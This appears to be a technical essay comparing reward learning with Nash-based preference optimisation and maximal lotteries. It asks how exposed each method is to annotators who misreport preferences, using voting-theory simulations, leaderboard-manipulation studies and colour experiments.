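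Copies of a response also affect the two methods differently. Suppose C and its paraphrases make up two thirds of the sampled responses instead of one third. If the policy uses average win rates with τ = 0.1, the threshold below which burying A benefits B supporters rises from a = 0.45 to a = 0.76. The Nash policy doesn't depend on that sample. If the reference policy's probability for C is split among paraphrases that annotators rate alike, their total equilibrium probability doesn't change, and the threshold stays at 0.46.

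### The price of the penalty

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites exact Condorcet consistency in favour of maximal lotteries. With the penalty, this property holds only approximately, and how good the approximation is depends on the reference policy.

A reference model that strongly favours one response can outweigh even unanimous annotators who prefer the other. If everyone prefers A to B, the labels add 5 to the log-odds of A at τ = 0.1. The trained model then produces A 99% of the time if the reference is evenly split, but only 13% of the time if the reference produces A once in a thousand times. When annotators are more divided, a smaller bias in the reference is enough to outweigh the majority. If 55% prefer A, the trained model produces A more than half the time only if the reference already does so at least 38% of the time.

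The two-response formula also shows how many votes a change in the reference model is worth. Raising the reference model's probability of B from 50% to 60% has the same effect as about 40 of 1,000 annotators switching their votes to B. Whoever builds the reference model therefore has far more influence than any single annotator, and the cap on misreporting doesn't limit that influence. Annotators have no vote on the reference model, though its influence may be benign, since it also keeps the policy from producing gibberish.

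In a large pool, regularisation can limit a lone liar's influence with less distortion of the policy. If τ shrinks like 1/√N, the cap falls towards zero while the policy approaches the maximal lottery. With 10,000 labels on each pair and τ = 0.01, one annotator can gain at most 0.005, and A still gets 99% in the running example. A pool of 20 needs τ = 0.5 for a cap of 0.05, and A then gets only 40%. Enlarging the pool doesn't help against a group whose share w stays fixed, because the group's cap, w/(2τ), doesn't depend on N.

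Ma and colleagues tested how regularisation affects performance in simulated contests with three voters, using a penalty on squared probabilities. Strengths up to 0.01 made no significant difference to how well the method found the true winners or to how far the best opponent could beat its policy, and stronger penalties made the method perform slightly worse. But at a strength of 0.01, the stability bound allows the policy to change by up to a hundred times as much as the payoffs, so a penalty weak enough not to reduce performance significantly guarantees little stability.

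Ma and colleagues' results on human votes from LM Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, suggest how unsteady a lightly penalised lottery can be. The candidates are 15 language models, and the regularisation strength is again 0.01. For English prompts that involved following instructions but no code or mathematics, their trained estimator gave DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43% each. The lottery computed from the pooled votes for the same kind of prompt gave GPT-4.1 58%. Nobody knows the true equilibrium, and they treat the comparison as descriptive. The subgroups could contain as few as 100 votes, spread over 105 possible pairs of models, so one or two people probably decided many of the contests.

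### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The cap holds at the equilibrium, so it protects annotators only if training reaches it, and majority cycles make that harder. In self-play, the policy trains against copies of itself. After the 45% bury A, a policy that keeps switching to the answer that beats its current one goes from A to C to B and back to A.

Suppose first that the developer resets the reference to the current policy after every round, so that

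π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

Let p be the maximal lottery, 50% A, 40% B and 10% C. In one round, KL(p ‖ π) changes by

log(average of e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ) over y drawn from π) − P(p ≻ π)/τ

The second term is 1/(2τ), because every response breaks even against p. The first is at least 1/(2τ), because π breaks even against itself and the exponential function is convex. The policy therefore never gets closer to the maximal lottery, and it moves away whenever some response does better against it than another. But Vojnović, studying a network of learners that includes this single learner as a special case, proves that the policy averaged over rounds is a maximal lottery up to a bounded error. He also proves that when every pair has a strict majority and there is no Condorcet winner, every policy that always gives the same response repels nearby policies. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy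 that always gives it attracts policies that are close enough. The false labels in the running example therefore prevent self-play from settling, which it could do with the true labels.

Keeping the reference fixed helps. Suppose that in each round the policy moves all the way to its best penalised reply against the previous policy. Vojnović shows that this converges geometrically whenever τ is above ½. Smaller values can work too. With three responses, a small error near the equilibrium is multiplied in each round by about

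√(π*(A) · π*(B) · π*(C)) · |M(A, B) + M(B, C) + M(C, A)| / (2τ)

With τ = 0.1 and honest labels, this factor is about 0.05, so training settles almost immediately. After the lie, it rises to 0.86 because the margins around the cycle add up to 1.0 instead of 0.1. With the lie and τ = 0.05, it is about 1.6, and the policy keeps circling. Real training takes much smaller steps, which should make it steadier, but the comparison shows that the lie affects the stability of training as well as its target.

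Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to avoid the circling. In this version of NLHF, the opponent is a blend of the current and initial policies. They prove that the last policy in the sequence converges to the regularised equilibrium. Older methods based on minimising regret usually guarantee this only for the mixture of all past policies, which a developer could deploy only by storing many copies of a large language model. A second version, Nash-EMA, approximates the mixture with a running average of the parameters. The proof for Nash-MD covers tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable probability for each response to each prompt. It doesn't apply to the neural networks that Munos and colleagues also trained on a summarisation task.

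Even a run that converges will stop slightly short, and small shortfalls matter here. Let g be the most that any opponent can gain against the trained policy in the regularised game. An inequality that Ma and colleagues use to control this error implies, for the KL penalty, that the policy can differ from the equilibrium by as much as

√(g/(2τ))

of the total probability. At τ = 0.1, a g of one percentage point allows a difference of 22 points. To bring the difference down to the half-point cap for one annotator in 1,000, g would have to be about 0.000005. Errors of this kind needn't favour a liar, but at ordinary levels of precision a developer couldn't promise annotators that the cap holds for the model they actually get.

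## How often misreporting pays in simulations and measured systems

Worst-case theorems prove that a voter can gain by misreporting in at least one electorate, but they don't show how common such electorates are. To estimate that, voting theorists generate thousands of electorates and count those where misreporting could help somebody. Most of this work concerns voters who rank a handful of candidates under rules that pick one winner.

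### Groups that know everyone else's ballots

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) compared 54 voting rules in elections with three candidates. Its main data came from 610 German opinion surveys, with a median of 1,012 respondents, who rated politicians on a scale. The paper treated every set of three politicians in a survey as one election, which gave 126,637 elections. It counted an election as manipulable if the voters who preferred some other candidate to the candidate who wins under honest voting could elect their preferred candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else voted honestly.

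| Rule | Elections some group could manipulate | Honest votes elect the candidate with the highest total rating |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 37.7% | 95.4% |
| Black | 23.1% | 95.2% |
| Minimax | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Nanson | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 2.0% | 95.2% |
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 51.8% |

All the rules between Borda and random dictatorship in the table are Condorcet-consistent, but they differ in what they do when there is no Condorcet winner. Black's rule falls back on the Borda count. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Condorcet-Hare repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places. Moving from Borda to minimax cuts the share of manipulable elections by more than half, and minimax performs almost as well as Borda when voters are honest.

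The sharper version of Kim and colleagues' rule approaches minimax in the limit, so burying A makes B win in the running example. Burying A fails under Condorcet-Hare, which eliminates C for having the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 55 to 45. B's supporters can still make B win, but only if between 5% and 15% of the electorate, all of them B's supporters, put C first, so that A is eliminated before C. The need for this coordination helps explain the low rate for Condorcet-Hare. But the rule requires first choices, so a developer who keeps only pairwise totals can't use it.

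Green-Armytage and colleagues also explain why Black's rule is never manipulable where Borda isn't. Suppose no group can gain by misreporting under Borda. Then no candidate beats the Borda winner by majority, because a majority that knows the other ballots can always elect whomever it likes under Borda. No other candidate can therefore be the Condorcet winner, so Black's rule elects the Borda winner too. Voters who prefer some other candidate B can't make B the Borda winner, by assumption, and they can't make B the Condorcet winner by lying either. The argument works for most well-known rules, and *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* reports that for most of them the improvement is strict.

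With three responses and no tied pairs, Black's rule is the same as Copeland scoring with a Borda tie-break. That tie-break let every B supporter gain in the running example, but Black's rule still does better than Borda alone across the survey elections. Copeland itself isn't among the 54 rules. Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, compared Copeland directly with Borda in three-candidate elections, for single voters and for coalitions, and concluded that Borda is significantly more vulnerable. They broke ties alphabetically, which matters because every three-way cycle is a tie under Copeland.

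The rules rank in a similar order in American survey data, in a model where voters and candidates have positions on eight issues, and in one where every division of voters among the rankings is equally likely. The order does not hold under impartial culture, where each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. With 99 voters, groups could manipulate nearly every election in that model under many of the rules, including Condorcet-consistent ones. Green-Armytage and colleagues consider impartial culture unrealistic because it makes elections too close. Close contests are more plausible among samples from one well-trained model, so the advantage of majority rules over Borda may be smaller there than the survey figures suggest.

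These rates also don't reflect how much the liars gain, how many must take part, or whether anyone would retaliate. A lie that requires 400 respondents to coordinate counts the same as one that requires three.

### How agreement changes the odds

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) varies the closeness of elections with a single number, θ. Each voter holds the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise a ranking drawn uniformly at random. Each voting rule has a critical value of θ. In a large electorate, some group of voters can almost always manipulate the result if θ is below that value, and almost never if θ is above it.

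For the rules that matter here, the critical values follow from the expected share of voters with each ranking. With m responses, Borda's is (m − 2)/(m + 1) and minimax's is 1/7, however long the list. Copeland's is at most ¼. To see why, let A be first in the reference ranking, and suppose that everyone who prefers D to A tries to make A lose to E. The annotators who prefer A to both D and E won't join in, and their share is

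θ + (1 − θ)/3

Once θ exceeds ¼, they are a majority and A remains the Condorcet winner.

| Responses | Borda | Copeland, at most | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 6 | 57% | 25% | 14% |
| 9 | 70% | 25% | 14% |

Borda gets worse as the list grows because burying a rival at the bottom of a longer list takes more points away from it. In this model, there is no clear reason to prefer Copeland with only three responses, but with nine, the most that OpenAI's annotators ranked at once, Borda needs far more agreement to prevent groups from gaining by misreporting.

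For three responses, the argument extends to maximal lotteries. If more than half of annotators rank A first, they can't gain from any change in the outcome, and the rest can't stop A from beating every other response. So no group can gain by misreporting under any Condorcet-consistent rule, including one that uses lotteries. In the running example, only 30% rank A first, so this protection doesn't apply.

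Durand checked the model against data from Netflix and from FairVote, an American organisation that promotes ranked-choice voting. The model ordered the rules by vulnerability roughly correctly on both datasets, although the absolute rates were very different. It was less accurate for Bucklin and some veto-based rules. Rules with the same theoretical threshold, such as minimax and ranked pairs, also had similar rates in the data.

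In this model, a large electorate almost always has a Condorcet winner at any θ above zero, but at θ = 10% a group can almost always manipulate minimax. The high share of Condorcet winners that Todd and Volić found in public elections is therefore compatible with frequent opportunities for groups to gain by lying.

### What one annotator would have to know

Someone who labels pairs of texts for a few hours knows far less than a coalition with full information. At the extreme, an annotator knows nothing about the others and regards every ranking by each of them as equally likely. If the rule treats all responses alike, the chance that a response wins then depends only on where this annotator places it. If the rule is also monotonic, placing a response higher never lowers its chance, so the annotator does best by reporting their true ranking. This holds for Borda as well as for the majority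 rules minimax and Copeland, when ties are broken by an even draw.

The rules differ when the annotator has some information about the others. Suppose a B supporter joins 20 annotators drawn at random from the population in the running example, and knows the population shares but not the labels of those 20.

- Under Borda, burying A turns a win for A into a tie with B whenever 11 of the others prefer A to B and 9 prefer B. That happens 18% of the time, so B's chance of winning rises by about nine points. The risk that C wins as a result is negligible.
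- Under Copeland, burying A changes something only if the others split 10 to 10 between A and C. That happens 1% of the time, and the result may then be a cycle that leaves the liar worse off.

Someone with only a rough idea of public opinion can therefore benefit from lying under Borda but gains almost nothing under Copeland. The difference arises because C is a weak response. If 49% of the population preferred C to A, the lie would change the result of the contest between them 18% of the time, as often as it mattered under Borda.

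*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) measured this more systematically by training over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically under eight voting rules. Each network acted as one voter in an election with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. It received that voter's utilities and one kind of partial information about the honest ballots, such as the winner, the number of first places for each candidate, or which candidate the majority preferred in each pair. The measure was the average gain in expected utility as a fraction of the gap between the voter's best and worst outcomes, so lies that backfired lowered the average.

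The networks learned to manipulate Borda easily, and small ones were enough. Minimax and Split Cycle, a rule that deletes the narrowest majority in each cycle, were the least manipulable of the eight overall. How large the difference was depended on the voter model:

| How voters' preferences arose | Result when networks knew at most the majorities and their margins |
|---|---|
| Independent random utilities | Networks could profit against all eight rules, most of all against Borda |
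| Rankings that tended to resemble a common one | The same pattern, with smaller gains |
| Distances between voters and candidates in two dimensions | Even the best networks made no profit against minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle |

Limiting the networks' information protected the majority rules more than Borda in some cases, but it only partly explains their low scores. A network given only the honest winner gained almost nothing, or lost, against minimax and Split Cycle. Networks given the direction of each majority captured a larger part of the possible gain against those two rules than against instant-runoff voting (another name for Hare's rule). Minimax then scored well mainly because few lies produced a gain, since the networks were fairly good at finding those that did. Black's rule was much more manipulable than minimax, apparently because it has Borda's weakness whenever there is no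 Condorcet winner.

With more candidates, a voter with full information gained more from misreporting, but the networks achieved a smaller fraction of that gain. Holliday and colleagues did not test Copeland or maximal lotteries. Their method can't handle more than six candidates because the network has to choose among all possible rankings.

An annotator has less information and fewer ways to misreport than even the poorly informed networks. Labelling a pair doesn't reveal which response is winning, and an annotator who is never shown A beside C can't falsely prefer C to A. The pool of voters is also often larger. Durand cites a result by Xia that, under impartial culture and many standard rules, the chance that a fixed small number of manipulators can change the outcome shrinks like one over the square root of the number of voters. At that rate, going from 21 annotators to 1,000 would make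 opportunities about seven times rarer. The rate is the same for all of those rules, so in a large pool, the number of annotators may matter more to a lone annotator than the choice of rule.

### Leaderboards built from pairwise votes

Public rankings of language models are the closest thing to a measured system. They use the same kind of data as reward learning, usually fit the same Bradley-Terry model, and give companies an obvious reason to cheat. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on a public set of over 100,000 LM Arena votes on 55 models. The simulations limited added votes to about 10% of the data and allowed at most ten added copies of a model.

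| Manipulation | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| False votes, chosen by recomputing the ranking each time | 20 places |
| False votes, chosen by a simple rule of thumb | 15 places |
| Extra copies of an existing model | 15 places |
| Votes concentrated on prompts that suit the favoured model | 15 places |
| Extra copies and selected prompts together | 45 places |

These are the largest effects for any model. Copies typically moved a model by one to seven places, and the combined method moved only nine models by more than ten. But false votes equal to less than 2% of the data could raise many models by two or three places. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move.

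Fleisig and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the Borda-like behaviour of the Bradley-Terry fit. In their results, as in the running example, false votes on pairs that didn't include a model could still help it. They tested one alternative, based on a version of the Borda count that gives each voter's first choice one point, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. It reduced the largest effect of adding copies from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average effect, to 2.8 places. They also cite some evidence from real voters for this variant. Observers found that strategic voting and nomination worked in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, but were far less effective in Nauru, which uses the variant. But the variant isn't Condorcet-consistent. On the honest rankings of the running example, it gives B 0.68 points and A 0.65, so B's supporters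 would win without lying.

They didn't test any Condorcet-consistent rule, so their results show that a Borda-like ranking can be manipulated, but not that a majority-based one would do better. Whether it would probably depends on the kind of manipulation. A maximal lottery ignores exact copies, so adding them would achieve nothing. Choosing favourable prompts would still work, because it changes the majorities themselves, even if every vote is honest. False votes could also work. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 1,485 pairs of models would have about 67, and the permitted false votes would add about seven per pair. That is enough to reverse any majority below about 55%, so a Copeland ranking of the same data could change too.

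A leaderboard also differs from an annotation project in that a company wants one model to rise and can bring in new voters, whereas the annotators in the running example are already voters and want a policy they like. Fleisig and colleagues also did not try to move a live ranking. They expect the number of votes needed to grow roughly in proportion to the data, and LM Arena's main text leaderboard has over five million votes. The simulated numbers are closer to the real scale on smaller leaderboards, such as those for code or search.

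Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, also work with LM Arena votes, but they mean something else by robustness. They ask what happens when the mix of prompts or people changes while everyone answers honestly. With the votes pooled, the maximal lottery put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse among speakers of some languages. Their alternative, a robust lottery, has the best worst case over a range of possible mixes. If w gives the weight of each group and M(w) the resulting margins, it solves

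maximise over p the minimum over w and q of Σ p(y) · M(w)(y, y′) · q(y′)

When the range covered every mix of language groups, the lottery spread over four models. The gap between win rates on the data used to compute the lottery and win rates on held-out votes fell from roughly 6% to about 2%.

This complicates Munos and colleagues' claim that lower sensitivity to the data distribution is an advantage of NLHF. Their claim concerns which responses people compare. Khalaf and colleagues show that the maximal lottery, which NLHF targets, can still be very sensitive to who does the comparing.

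A method that is robust to changes in the mix of groups isn't necessarily robust to lying. In the running example, A and B have the same margin over C in every honest mix of the three groups, because each group ranks both above C or both below it. When the 45% lie, A loses to C but B still beats C. No honest mix produces those margins, so a guarantee over honest mixes doesn't cover the lie.

A robust lottery may still resist burying as a side effect. If it guards against every possible mix in the running example, the worst opponent in each group is that group's favourite, and the lottery gives A, B and C a third each. Burying A doesn't change any group's favourite, so the lottery stays the same. This protection has drawbacks, since A gets only a third even on honest labels and a group's size has no influence. It also depends on the developer knowing which group supplied each label, and real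 language groups are far from unanimous. Khalaf and colleagues didn't test any of this with false votes.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained language models by both reward learning and NLHF on strategically misreported labels and compared how much the misreporting annotators gained. The nearest work studies one side of the question. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse how a strategic annotator can damage reward-based methods, but their proofs cover only the worst case. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes adjusting each annotator's weight over time to make honest reporting the better strategy. In its model, simple averaging fails to identify the most accurate annotator, so total error grows in proportion to time, while the proposed method's error grows only with the square root of time. In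 simulations, the method outperforms existing schemes. It assumes that some annotators are more accurate than others, which is a different problem from annotators wanting different things.

The voting simulations are a weak substitute, partly because their rules choose one candidate with certainty, except for random dictatorship and random draws between tied winners. A trained policy is a distribution shaped by a reference model and a penalty. In the running example, a moderate penalty was enough to make lying almost equally attractive under reward learning and the Nash policy. The large gap between Borda and minimax in the survey elections could therefore be much smaller for such a policy.

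The survey elections also differ from annotation in their data. About a thousand people rated every politician, so each contest rested on hundreds of opinions. Annotators compare only a few of the texts a model could write, and a neural network can spread the effect of a false label to other prompts. Annotators can also repeat a misreport, while a voter has one ballot. If an annotator always marks down a certain style of answer across hundreds of prompts, the model may learn the pattern even if no single label matters. None of the simulations includes the spread of false labels to other prompts or the effect of repeating them.

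Researchers could test directly whether misreporting pays by simulating groups with known preferences, without needing dishonest annotators. They could generate one set of honest labels and another in which one group misreports, then train a model on each set with each method. For each method, they would measure how much better the model trained on the group's false labels satisfies its true preferences than the model trained on its honest labels. The penalties would have to be set so that the two methods produce similar policies from honest labels. Otherwise the comparison would mostly reflect how far each policy had moved from the reference model.

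## The costs of randomised answers and of giving up a scalar reward

Ties aside, a maximal lottery randomises between responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the running example, burying A changes a policy that always returns A into one that returns A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. The main effect users would notice is inconsistent answers.

### Different answers to the same question

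Suppose the prompt asks whether to invest some savings. Response A explains the options without choosing, B recommends investing, and C declines to give financial advice. A language model that always returns A would still word the explanation differently from one attempt to the next. The lottery that follows the lie varies the substance too, so that two people who ask the same question get different kinds of answer 58% of the time.

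Developers can make a model's answers vary less by lowering the temperature, which makes the model favour likely words when sampling. Doing this to a maximal lottery would change its probabilities and remove the property that justified using it. If each response were a single word, a temperature of ½ would square the probabilities and turn 50/40/10 into about 60/38/2. At zero, the model would always return A, although 70% of the reports place A below C.

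The case for randomising is strongest when the reports that form the cycle are honest. Whichever response a deterministic model returned, a majority would prefer another one, and a lottery at least avoids always disappointing the same majority. However, the lottery's probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. If the cyclic reports were honest, the 25% who favour C would get it only 10% of the time.

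Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. Randomness also lets people ask again until they get an answer they like. If a refusal had a 50% chance of being drawn, someone who asked five times would have a 97% chance of getting another answer at least once. Auditing is harder too, because an auditor can't tell from one bad answer whether the model has malfunctioned or the lottery has worked as intended. Estimating a 40% share to within five percentage points would take about 370 samples.

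A developer could instead draw the answer once for each user and keep it. Different users would still get different answers, and each user would have to get the same answer however they worded the question. Drawing once per user wouldn't change the incentive to lie, since a B supporter faces the same odds before the draw.

Randomising also carries a risk of returning an answer that most people dislike, such as C after the lie. Some protection comes from the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group. Honest reports put only A in this set, but the lie brings in all three. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study which versions of the Nash game stay inside the set. They replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ and assume that no pair is tied. The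 game always returns a Condorcet winner exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½

A preference model can therefore get the size of every majority wrong and still find the Condorcet winner, provided it gets the directions right. Staying inside the Smith set takes more. If Ψ is continuous at ½, it also requires

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t

This requires a trained preference model's estimates for "y beats y′" and "y′ beats y" to add up to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use, including the one in the original work on NLHF, don't guarantee this, so the trained policy may return responses from outside the set. Averaging the model's estimates over both orders of presentation would fix the problem. A Bradley-Terry reward never has this problem, because swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the reward difference.

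These conditions don't distinguish rules that reward lying from rules that don't. The log-odds payoff log(t/(1 − t)) satisfies them, and after the lie it gives 51% A, 39% B and 9% C, so B supporters gain if they value A at less than 0.81. Hoang's version, which counts only the direction of each majority, also keeps the policy inside the Smith set, but the same lie benefits fewer B supporters under that version.

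### Large minorities can still get nothing

When a Condorcet winner exists, the policy that solves the unpenalised game always gives that response, even if 49% of people prefer another. An alternative target, preference matching, gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its Bradley-Terry reward, so a 51 to 49 split between two responses produces answers in the same proportion. Reward learning with β = 1 and a uniform reference already does this.

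Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can make the Nash game do the same in general. Let the target give response i probability π_i. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference between i and j depends only on π_i/π_j, so let the payoff for naming i against j be f(π_i/π_j), with a fixed payoff c₀ when both players name the same response. For the target to be the only solution, it must earn the same average payoff against every response. Requiring this for every possible target forces f to have the form

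f(x) = c₁ · log x + c₂ + c₃/x

With n responses, the target's average payoff against response j then contains the terms

−c₁ · log π_j + (c₀ − c₂ + c₃(n − 1)) · π_j

These must cancel for every target and every n, so c₁ and c₃ are zero and c₂ equals c₀. The payoff is then constant, so every policy is a solution. A payoff that depends on n can avoid this, but nobody knows how many responses a language model could give.

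The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty, and such a game can come close to preference matching. With two responses, an even reference and τ = 0.25, a 51% majority gets its answer 51% of the time and a 75% majority gets it 73% of the time. The match worsens as the majority grows, and a 90% majority gets its answer 83% of the time.

Another remedy is to show several answers and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that drawing several answers from a Nash policy may add almost nothing, because the policy can collapse to one response. They propose a game with k + 1 players in which a player wins if the user prefers that player's response to all the others. In a symmetric equilibrium each player wins with probability 1/(k + 1), and nobody can do better by switching. So k draws from the equilibrium policy include something the user likes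 at least as much as any given alternative with probability at least

k/(k + 1)

No method can guarantee more. With one draw this is the familiar 50% of NLHF, and with two it is 67%.

In the running example, two draws from the honest Nash policy are both A, and 45% of people would rather have B. Two draws from an even mixture of A and B do better, because for any single alternative, on average at most 25% of people prefer it to both draws. This requires the developer to generate two answers and the user to read both.

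### What the colour experiments found

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests some of these differences on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model. Every example uses the same prompt, which asks for a favourite colour. For each of 2,048 comparisons, the researchers drew two colours at random, drew a simulated person and recorded which colour that person preferred. They then trained one copy of the model with a fitted reward and a standard reinforcement learning method (PPO), and another with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), whose target is the maximal lottery.

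| Simulated people | Reward learning | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red over green over blue, three rank blue over red over green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five people, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | One arbitrary colour, green in the reported run | Each colour about 33% of the time |

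The paper counts red in the first row as a failure because most people rank blue first, but that judgement is disputable. Two of the five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so if a second choice is worth half as much as a first, red gives the higher average utility (0.70 against 0.60). Halpern and colleagues say Borda-like scoring tends to favour widely acceptable responses over polarising ones, though critics of the Borda count reply that it also favours bland ones.

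The first row also shows what burying would look like. Suppose the two red supporters truly preferred blue to green. Honest Borda scores would then be 8 for blue, 7 for red and 0 for green. Burying blue would produce exactly the preferences in the first row. Reward learning returned red for those preferences, but self-play returned blue, so the lie would have gained the red supporters nothing under self-play. However, the experiment doesn't include the honest version of this electorate. It is also an easy case for a majority rule because blue is the first choice of 60%, so no group could gain by lying under any Condorcet-consistent rule.

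The third row shows an example of a successful lie. When the three groups of the running example are equally large, burying A turns a certain win for A into an equal chance for each of the three responses. In the experiment, the self-play model learned to give each response with about that probability, so B's supporters could expect to get their favourite about a third of the time instead of never.

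The cycle was also easy to learn because each majority in it was two to one and, with about 680 comparisons per pair, sampling noise would typically move a share by only about three percentage points. The experiments don't test narrow margins, where small errors can change the lottery completely, and they use single colours as answers rather than paragraphs.

### Scores, margins and what each one hides

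A scalar reward gives every response its own number. Developers can use that number to rank samples, filter training data, check whether longer answers score higher, or select the best of several drafts. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 evaluations, whereas a full set of pairwise estimates takes 4,950. A developer with a preference model can still get one number per response by averaging its win rate against a fixed panel of others, but this average is a Borda score, which brings back the incentive to bury rival responses by ranking them insincerely low.

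The lottery has no comparable number for a response on its own. After the lie, B has a 40% chance if C is on the list and no chance if C is removed, because A still beats B. The experiment with green removed doesn't show this dependence, because green had zero probability in the original lottery and removing such a response leaves the lottery unchanged. Maximal lotteries don't satisfy the ordinary version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which labels about C could never affect the choice between A and B, though *Jackpot!* defends them as satisfying it "in a probabilistic sense".

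Halpern and colleagues counter that a single reward hides disagreement by forcing all comparisons onto one scale. After the lie, the fitted rewards look like any other ranking, so a developer who sees only those rewards would miss the cycle and the majority that still prefers A to B.

A developer who trains on a scalar reward can still keep the comparisons and check how well the rewards predict each contest. The lie in the running example makes these predictions much less accurate. Such a jump in error would be a good reason to investigate, although a sincere cycle would cause it too. Much of the audit value therefore comes from keeping the pairwise data, whichever training method the developer uses.

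Margins also hide disagreement, since strong opposing views and general indifference can produce the same split. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases, but two can identify the whole distribution of opinion under mild structural conditions. To use this result, a developer must record which labels came from the same person.

### What the welfare guarantee buys

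The strongest welfare argument for maximal lotteries concerns distortion. Each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the chosen policy's average utility, across all utilities that could have produced the comparisons. A distortion of 1 means the policy always achieves the highest possible average utility.

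Halpern and colleagues present the main bounds, which come from *Distortion of AI Alignment* by Gölz and colleagues. Each annotator prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′))), where a larger η means more decisive labels. For large η and without a KL penalty, the worst cases are:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Reward learning | At least about η, at most of order η² |
| Maximal lottery, target of NLHF | At most about η/2 |
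| Any method given one comparison per annotator | At least about η/2 |

The maximal lottery thus achieves the best possible guarantee, up to terms that matter less as η grows. With a KL penalty, NLHF keeps this guarantee relative to the best policy that is equally close to the reference policy.

An example with two responses, X and Y, shows where η/2 comes from. Let η be 10, and suppose one annotator in ten values Y at 1 and X at 0, while the others value X at 0.023 and Y at 0. The others' preference is so weak that they choose X only about 56% of the time, but this is enough for X to win just over half of all comparisons. The lottery therefore always returns X, which has an average utility of about 0.021. Y has an average utility of 0.1, nearly five times as much.

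As annotators become perfectly decisive, the bound grows without limit, so it doesn't constrain the running example. It also assumes that the labels reflect people's true utilities. If second choices in that electorate are again worth half as much as first choices, A gives an average utility of 0.65. After the lie, a reward-maximising policy returns B and gives 0.60, the maximal lottery gives 0.59, and splitting the Copeland tie evenly gives 0.50. The majority rules weaken the liars' control over the result in this case, but their mixtures include C, which lowers average utility.

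Randomisation has a clearer advantage when a rule knows full rankings and each person's utilities add up to one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) summarises the results for this setting, where the best possible distortion with m alternatives grows like m² for deterministic rules and like √m for randomised ones. In a different setting, where a person's disutility from an alternative is their distance to it, Copeland has a fixed bound of 5 and the best deterministic rule achieves 3.

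The other benefit, indifference to exact copies, is useful but limited. Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can change a maximal lottery, however close they are to the original. Some changes are harmless. For example, if 51% prefer a new wording of A to the old one and both wordings beat B and C, all the probability moves to the new wording. Approximate copies cause more trouble when the margins between answers that differ in substance are as narrow as those between paraphrases.

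### Moving in turn

Pásztor and colleagues avoid the need to randomise by changing the order of play. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, a Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. Mixing no longer protects the Leader, because the Follower responds to the answer actually given. Without a penalty, the Leader can therefore always choose a single response:

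maximise over y the minimum over y′ of P(y ≻ y′)

This is the minimax rule from the voting simulations. With KL penalties, the solution is unique but random again.

Pásztor and colleagues don't analyse misreporting. Minimax returns A on honest labels and B after the 45% bury A. The Leader therefore does the same, and every B supporter gains from the change.

The lie fails if users see only the Follower's answer, because the Follower responds to B with A, which beats it 55 to 45. Users get A with or without the lie. B's supporters can instead all rank A last, while some of them, making up between 20% and 25% of the electorate, also rank C above B. The Leader then returns C, and the Follower answers with B. This lie requires precise coordination, because if that share exceeds 25%, C beats both rivals and users get C.

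The Follower is also useful for a single user who wants another answer. In a cycle with three equal groups, two draws from the Nash policy include the user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. Using a Leader and a Follower raises these figures to 67% and 100%, because the Follower moves round the cycle instead of repeating earlier answers.

To test the method, Pásztor and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, using a preference model based on 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. They compared it with a reward-based method (RLOO) and with Nash-MD. The table shows average scores from the preference model, not judgements by people:

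| Answers from | Against the original model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 72% | 61% | – |
| Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Follower | 80% | 66% | 59% |

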